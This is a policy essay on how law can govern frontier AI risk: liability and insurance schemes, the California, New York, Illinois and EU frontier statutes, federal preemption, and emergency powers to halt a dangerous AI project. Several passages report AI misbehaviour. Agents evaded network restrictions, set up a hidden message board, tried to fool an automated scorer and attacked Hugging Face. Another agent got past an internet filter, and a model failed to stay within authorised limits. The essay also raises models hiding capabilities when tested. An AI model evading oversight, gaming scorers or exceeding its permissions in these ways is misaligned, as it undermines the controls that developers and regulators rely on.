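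Companies can contribute to a race in ways they can't be sued for. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the leader cuts corners in response and causes an accident, the victims can't plausibly sue the company that published the model. Liability also gives companies too little reason to do safety research that their competitors could copy for free, so Weil would fund that research with prizes and subsidies. Liability has little influence on governments, which can often refuse to be sued, so it would matter much less if a government took over the leading AI projects.

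### Whether liability should lead or fill gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability should support regulation and fill in where there is none. They doubt it can do more, partly because liability law develops slowly. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. They also worry about a winner's curse, in which the companies that press ahead are the ones that most underestimate the danger. An executive who is sure his model is safe won't fear a lawsuit over it, but regulation can still require him to take precautions.

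Weil would instead put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps. He argues that regulators know less than developers, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He also argues that rules are good at spreading known safety practices but poor at making companies invent new ones, which he sees as the priority for AI. To address the complaint that liability works too slowly, he asks legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case. To check overconfident executives, he proposes compulsory insurance, so that a less optimistic insurer has to approve the risk.

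If insurance is compulsory, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because a company could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. In effect, the insurer grants a licence. Both sides also agree that following official safety rules should not automatically protect a company from lawsuits.

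Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In 2026 he wrote that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that liability couldn't be the main way to deal with them. He is probably right about catastrophes, because Weil's plan depends on awards the Constitution may not allow and on warning shots that may not come. For accidents that a company can pay for, Weil's case for relying on liability remains strong.

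### What insurers will cover

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. He told AXRP that policies usually cover at most around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. If a company could buy $100 billion of cover, it would owe ordinary compensation up to that amount, and punitive damages would address only the risk of larger harms. California, where several leading developers are based, would have to change its law first, because its courts don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

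Insurers prefer losses that are random, limited in size and possible to estimate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) assesses AI using criteria like these, which go back to the economist Baruch Berliner. An AI catastrophe fits them poorly because insurers have no past claims from which to calculate a premium, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

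Insurers are nevertheless starting to cover ordinary AI accidents. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that they have begun to offer policies specifically for AI liability, citing Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. Older policies that don't mention AI may also cover some claims. For instance, professional liability insurance could cover bad advice from a chatbot, but harm from an agent that gradually drifts from its task might need a special clause. Other policies exclude AI.

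Insurers also face a version of the judgment-proof problem. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a $1 trillion one. It therefore has good reason to make accidents less likely, but much less reason to stop a large accident from becoming a catastrophe.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made plant operators buy insurance but limited how much they could owe. According to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020), the limit was $560 million from 1959 to 1982. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes today's three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear companies together pay about the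 next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest. (Strictly, the act obliges Congress to decide on further compensation after the accident, so victims have no guaranteed sum.)

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes and near misses, and would have to carry insurance up to a cap. The cap need not make them more careless, because bankruptcy already limits how much a company can lose. If the law sets the cap well above what the company owns and makes it insure the full amount, the company faces more of the cost than it does now. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would produce any more care.

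He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants and advise operators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the insurers seem to set prices successfully for each site, though policy limits protect them from the worst losses. The operators also police each other through an industry institute, which once got two senior executives fired by showing their company's board the warnings the two had ignored.

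Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. A cap on liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. Price-Anderson was designed to get plants built and victims compensated, so its success at both is weak evidence that a similar scheme would deter an AI catastrophe.

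### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against risks that no private insurer will take, and charge them a fee for every large training run. The fee would depend on the risk, so a company with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm would pay $10 million. The US government also charged nuclear operators for its protection, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

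Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee doesn't depend on a warning shot, and the company pays it even if nothing ever goes wrong. It also avoids the constitutional limit on punitive damages, because it is closer to a tax. It could even discourage companies from risking human extinction, although Trout concedes that no government could pay out afterward.

The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to call a disaster likely and 25% do, those 25% earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest. A developer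 would still want a low fee, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when calculating its fee.

The method is better at eliciting experts' estimates than at making those estimates accurate. If experts put the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the fee rises from $10 million to $100 million, and no record of past catastrophes can show which estimate is correct. Weil's juries would have the same problem, but they would at least have evidence from one system's failure.

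Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, the government adds the square roots of the contributions, squares the total and tops up the project's funding to that amount. A project with $1 million from one developer would get nothing extra, while one with $250,000 from each of four developers would end up with $4 million. This would give companies a reason to pay for research that helps all of them.

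*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state insurance can also leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that governments would probably rescue a vital industry or help disaster victims anyway, so they might as well charge companies beforehand. This argument holds only if the fee reflects the risk, since an underpriced guarantee would encourage companies to take more risk.

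### What legislatures have done

By 2026 American legislatures had begun to pass AI liability laws, which Ramakrishnan describes as mostly concerned with harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. California has barred developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. No state appears to have enacted Weil's punitive damages or Trout's fee.

The European Union has gone further on strict liability. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so even a careful developer can owe compensation for injuries caused by a defective AI system. Victims still have to show that the system was defective. The directive also provides only for compensation, so it gives developers no more reason than before to worry about harm beyond what they can pay.

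## What frontier AI statutes require, and how they define their target

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that give developers of the most powerful models duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. Most of these duties are to publish or report information. Only the European law clearly gives officials the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

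### Which models and harms the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and then Illinois adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

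The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in both New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

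- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are far below the harms that many people in the debate fear. The threshold in the Delphi survey of AI experts was 20,000 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for financial losses. But the definition leaves out some large harms. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to, their deaths would not meet the definition because they would be separate incidents.

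The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The act specifies no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
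|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue at which full duties apply | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million | no minimum |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 | no |

### What developers must do

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects its model weights from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this or punish safety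 staff who report a serious danger.

The act doesn't say what a framework must promise, but a company that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. This makes voluntary promises binding, which is useful if the promises are strong, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that regrets a promise can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

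New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires faster incident reports. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Nothing in the act lets the state refuse a filing because the model is dangerous, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

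An earlier version of the RAISE Act was stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor negotiated changes that she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, notes that the legislature's version let the attorney general seek an injunction to block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act does not include that power. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

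Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill before final passage, the auditor sees unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to what it finds. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the act and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

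The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

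### What counts as a reportable incident

The reporting duties in California and New York cover only four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that harm has already occurred: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

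Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident at all, it was probably under the fourth heading. California could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they set up a hidden message board and got around network restrictions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company, and that a break-in with limited losses didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore arguably did not have to report the most important AI incident of the year, even though the law was passed to reveal such incidents.

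Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report any unauthorised escape from their controls, whether or not it hurts anyone. But developers would then have to report many trivial cases, such as an agent opening a folder it was told to leave alone, and a small agency could struggle to find the serious ones among them.

### One model under two laws

Suppose that in 2027 a San Francisco company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in California and Europe.

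A company doesn't need anyone's permission to start training a frontier model. At this stage, California only requires it to have a published framework, and the EU only requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations.

While testing the finished model, the company finds that the model can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous pathogen. Its researchers are already using the model in their work. California will receive a summary of the risks of this internal use, perhaps months later, but SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order the company to stop.

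The company's framework promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards, but the company releases it anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar product. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for that violation, an amount the company earns in about 26 minutes. He might also seek an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, but that would be an untested use of both laws. If the company had weakened its framework before the release, he might have no violation to cite.

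In Europe, the company doesn't need approval before release either, but it must assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of its own framework. The Commission can demand documents and test the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can then ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Neither law clearly provides a way to stop the model before this stage.

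The Commission's power comes late and covers only the European market. The company could withdraw the model there and keep selling it in California. A recall also could not retrieve weights the company had already published. If the model had escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, the Commission would not yet have had anything to withdraw.

### Thresholds of computing power

All four laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

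operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers (counting only those it uses for each token) and the tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the states' threshold. Halving the parameters brings it down to 6 × 10²⁵, which is under the states' threshold but over the EU's.

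But computing power doesn't directly measure what a model can do. DeepSeek built its reasoning model of January 2025 on a base model that used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. Training that base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the states' threshold and a third of the EU's. As methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach any given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, which is below both thresholds.

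Developers can also make a model more capable without much more training, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by training a small model on the output of a large one. The state laws count the computing power used for a model's original training and later modifications, but they don't mention the computing power used to generate its training data with another model.

Treaties on nuclear weapons also rely on measurable inputs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. That number works because physics limits how far engineering can reduce the amount needed. Nobody knows of a similar limit for the inputs to dangerous AI.

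California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power meets the first two criteria well and the third passably. But only the legislature can change the definitions, so Winter and Bullock's complaint about the threshold in SB 1047 could apply here too. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

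The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train the world's most powerful model without being a large frontier developer. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and the languages it supports, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or a risk assessment. The threshold is meant to spare small companies, which is sensible for most of them, but a company with enough money to train a frontier model can probably afford to write a safety framework.

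*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) makes a broader objection to such thresholds. General-purpose models have so many uses that those uses share little beyond technical features, such as model size and computing power. Regulators choose these features because they are easy to measure, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and Barocas would mainly regulate uses and their effects instead. This is good advice for AI that screens job applicants, because the employer is a known business that a regulator can inspect. It helps much less against a terrorist, who won't comply with a rule on use, or an AI agent that escapes before anyone uses it.

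### Definitions by outcome

A legislature could ban the outcome it fears, for instance by forbidding anyone to build AGI or a system that could cause human extinction. Such a law would not become obsolete when training methods changed. It would be easy to explain to voters, and a company couldn't avoid it by using fewer chips.

Nobody can show a breach until the system exists. A developer halfway through a training run can truthfully say that it doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do. A prosecutor would have to prove that the system could cause extinction, which experts dispute even in general terms, and the best evidence would come too late to prevent the harm. People also have to be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. A company that can't tell whether its next model would be illegal might stop harmless work, or decide that the law is too vague to enforce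 and ignore it.

A ban on AGI would also have to choose a definition. If the statute used the psychological definition, a company could comply by giving its system a better notes file instead of long-term memory, even though the system might be just as dangerous.

Campaigners can reasonably describe their goal as a ban on AGI, but the statute needs to forbid something officials can observe earlier, such as a very large training run or a specific ability that tends to appear before the feared one.

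### Definitions by capability

The third option is to define the target by what a model can do, such as copying itself to other computers or helping a novice make a pathogen. This definition is closer to the danger than one based on computing power, and more specific than a ban on AGI. But someone has to test for these abilities, and tests can miss them. Wang and Barocas point out that the same model can behave very differently depending on how people prompt it or adapt it after training. A tester who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried the right prompt. A model that can recognise a test might also hide what it can do.

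Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides how to assess them, which limits how independent the tests are. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law.

In addition, nobody can fully test a model before training it. A capability rule can block a release, or halt training partway if the developer tests along the way, but a rule that governs whether training may begin has to rely on computing power. The most promising design therefore combines the two, so that a large training run triggers independent tests and the results determine which duties or restrictions apply. Smaller models would still escape unless officials could order tests on them too, for example after an incident or when a cheap model matched the scores of an expensive one. The EU comes closest to this design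 because it presumes that large models are risky but also lets the Commission designate capable smaller ones.

### What experts expected the law to do

In January and February 2025, before any of these American laws had passed, RAND asked 24 US experts on AI technology and policy which legal measures could make developers reduce the risk of catastrophe. Like the survey of AI risks described earlier, this was a Delphi study. Over three rounds, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of measure were. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results.

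The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks, and in voluntary safety standards. The measures they found least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI. They also thought Congress was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

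By July 2026, about 17 months after the experts' last answers, Illinois had enacted mandatory audits and three states had made safety disclosures compulsory. If the experts thought no American legislature would require audits soon, they were too pessimistic. But the first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so the experts may still be right that audits do little to prevent catastrophe. Their forecast about Congress has held so far, and Romanosky and colleagues correctly suggested that progress might depend on the states. The study had only 24 participants, who answered before the incidents of 2026, so it is more useful as a record of expert opinion at the time than as a guide to what works now.

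The state laws also resemble the experts' favoured measures more than the word "mandatory" suggests, because each company writes its own standard, called a framework, and the state then makes the company keep to it. The laws mostly lack an incentive to find risks. Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for dangerous flaws. SB 53 protects safety employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no similar protection.

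### Whether federal law will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly in a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, so the state frontier laws remained in place.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it began work in January. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for legislation under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times'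 *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The same proposal would stop states from penalising developers when other people use their products to break the law, which could remove some of the liability for misuse discussed earlier. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt some state AI laws where they conflict with it.

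None of this overrides a state law by itself. An executive order is not a statute, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, so the administration has to persuade courts to accept fragile or untested legal theories. But the pressure has swayed some legislators. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state could have lost $900 million in broadband funding.

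Congress can preempt state AI laws but has struggled to agree on how. The Senate once rejected a broad proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would face federal rules stricter than any state's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, compared with $1 million in California.

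That would be a good trade for safety if Congress kept the federal duties and funded the agency that enforces them. But three years is a long time in AI, as Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who withdrew his own frontier AI bill this year, objects in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the doubling times discussed earlier, the tasks AI agents can complete would become about 35 times longer over that period at the slower rate and about 500 times longer at the faster one.

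In July the two lawmakers moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill would put the federal government in charge of the matters now covered by the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

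Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would use "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

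Technology companies want a single national standard so that they don't have to follow fifty different laws. This argument is fairly weak for frontier safety at present, because the three state laws use almost the same definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all of them. California and New York also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and the Illinois bill would do the same if the federal rule also required independent audits. The argument would become stronger if other states passed frontier laws with different definitions.

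Floor preemption would raise the harder question of who decides whether a state law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists this as an open issue. Suppose the federal law required two audits a year and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required one audit a year and reports within 72 hours. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state law, but one that compared them provision by provision would keep the 72-hour deadline. The second approach protects more, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by writing it into the bill.

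At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Some groups want the new Congress to go beyond disclosure and audits. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk.

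## Whether governments can lawfully stop a dangerous AI project

Congress has not given federal officials clear authority to halt an AI project, so in an emergency they would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Suppose that on a Monday in 2027 they learn that a company in California will finish training a new system that Friday. Government testers who have tried an early version think it could show someone with ordinary biology training how to start a pandemic. The company disagrees and intends to continue.

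Officials would probably begin by asking the company to stop, which sometimes works. In June 2026, at the government's request, one developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the company refused, officials would need a legal power they could use within days.

### Emergency and defence-production powers

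The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two main ways to direct private companies for national defence. He can make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that a government could use these powers against a dangerous model by ordering the company to put other work first, or by directing scarce chips to companies that meet safety conditions. In the Friday case, officials could order the company to spend the next month running its existing models for government customers, which would leave no computing power for training.

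This would be a very aggressive use of the act. During the Covid pandemic, the government used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made, whereas here it would be trying to stop production. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the allocation power has hardly been used since the Korean War and is largely untested.

Export controls can quickly restrict access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners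 two weeks later and ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had advised companies three times that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown also notes that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Still, the government had taken two leading models off the market within hours.

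A similar letter would help less in the Friday case. It would keep the company's foreign employees away from the system and block its release abroad, but American employees could finish the training. If the danger is that the system escapes before release, an export order might do nothing to prevent it.

Two emergency laws fit even less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreigners, but only after declaring an emergency that comes at least substantially from abroad. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could help with navigation. A very literal reading might include a data centre, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that a president will use it that way.

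| Law | What officials could order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Use the computing power for other work | Untested for this purpose |
| Export controls | Keep foreign nationals away from the model | American staff could finish it |
| Emergency economic powers | Block deals with foreigners | The project may not need any |
| Communications Act | Close the data centre | Congress was thinking of radio |

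The Defense Production Act is therefore the best of these options. Disobeying an order under it is a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. The judge can rule on that request within days. At that stage, officials would only have to persuade the judge to leave the order in place while the case continued.

### What the company could argue in court

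The company's best argument would be that Congress never gave officials this power. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims vast authority over the economy. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 1952, the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because no statute allowed it.

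The government would have a decent reply, since the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president direct companies. An order diverting one company's computers for a month is much closer to the Act's text than a permanent licensing system. The reply would weaken if the order lasted longer or covered more companies.

The company could also argue that the shutdown was a taking and demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The government would almost certainly owe compensation if it took over the data centre and ran it, but it might owe nothing for ordering the company to stop. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered inessential, to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the closure was not a taking, partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

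A permanent ban on a system that cost $10 billion to build would be harder to defend on this ground, although owners generally have no right to use property in ways that endanger the public. An owner who wins a takings claim usually receives compensation afterwards, not a court order lifting the ban, so the takings clause affects who pays for a shutdown more than whether officials can order one. Closing the whole business for two weeks would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about $770 million in sales.

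The objection has more force against proposals to take ownership than against a pause, which leaves shareholders with everything they owned before. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* raises it against a plan for the government to take half the shares in the largest AI companies without paying for them.

Free speech matters most when an order forbids publication. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software, because source code can be a form of expression. The Institute thinks the case for protecting model weights may be weaker, since people can't read them and they only tell a computer what to do. An order to halt training should be even easier to defend, because the company isn't yet publishing anything. An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend because, as Rozenshtein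 explains, it might force a company to express values it rejects if training decisions count as editorial choices. The courts have not settled this. Officials may therefore find it easier to stop a model than to change its behaviour.

### A pause power or a state-run project

Congress could remove the doubt about authority by passing a law for such emergencies. One model is a proposed British amendment, described by TechRound, that would let the government order data centres to shut down. Operators would need systems that can carry out the order and would have to take part in emergency exercises. They would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. The exercises are a good idea because the legal power to close a data centre is useless if nobody there knows how to do it safely.

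*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, goes much further and would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI, so the ban has the same difficulties as other bans defined by outcome.

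In *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, Salib argues that nationalizing AI would do more harm than good, and that a government power to pause it, along with taxes, could address problems from catastrophic risk to inequality. Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects nationalization anyway. As Winter and Bullock describe his view, national security concerns will lead the US government to bar private companies from building transformative AI and to spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028.

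A state-run project would have some safety advantages. It would end the race among American companies, and a government could probably protect model weights from spies better than a company can. But the same officials would be responsible for building the system and judging its danger, and they would be racing China. If they ignored a warning, no outside regulator could overrule them. A pause power keeps those two responsibilities separate, which is a strong reason to prefer it. Its main disadvantage is that officials have to notice the danger in time.

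Nationalization would also concentrate power. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that a central government AI would be more dangerous than a central bank digital currency and could be turned against conservatives. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expects companies to put more effort into pleasing politicians than into competing.

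Officials can also abuse a power to pause AI projects. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have stretched the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Anthropic says the June export order was based on a minor way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed only software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but the government's retreat after 18 days suggests that the order was at least hasty.

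Despite that experience, Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. One protection would be to limit any order against a single company to a short period, with a quick hearing before a judge, and to apply any longer halt to every frontier developer.

For a longer halt, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Customers would keep the models they already have, and companies would keep earning money. A milder version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Auditors inside the companies could check these figures. The rule would also be hard to use against one disfavoured company, because it would apply to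 all companies equally.

The group's preferred system is more ambitious. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and government would set a limit, for instance 1% a month. Even under that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group's example assumes that going at full speed would carry a 75% risk. The group concedes that a malicious government could misuse these estimates more easily than a rule about computing power, because they would depend on assessors' judgement.

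### Companies that stop by themselves

Both leading American developers voluntarily paused some work in 2026. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some training of models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests.

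OpenAI soon had to stop work again after an agent got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

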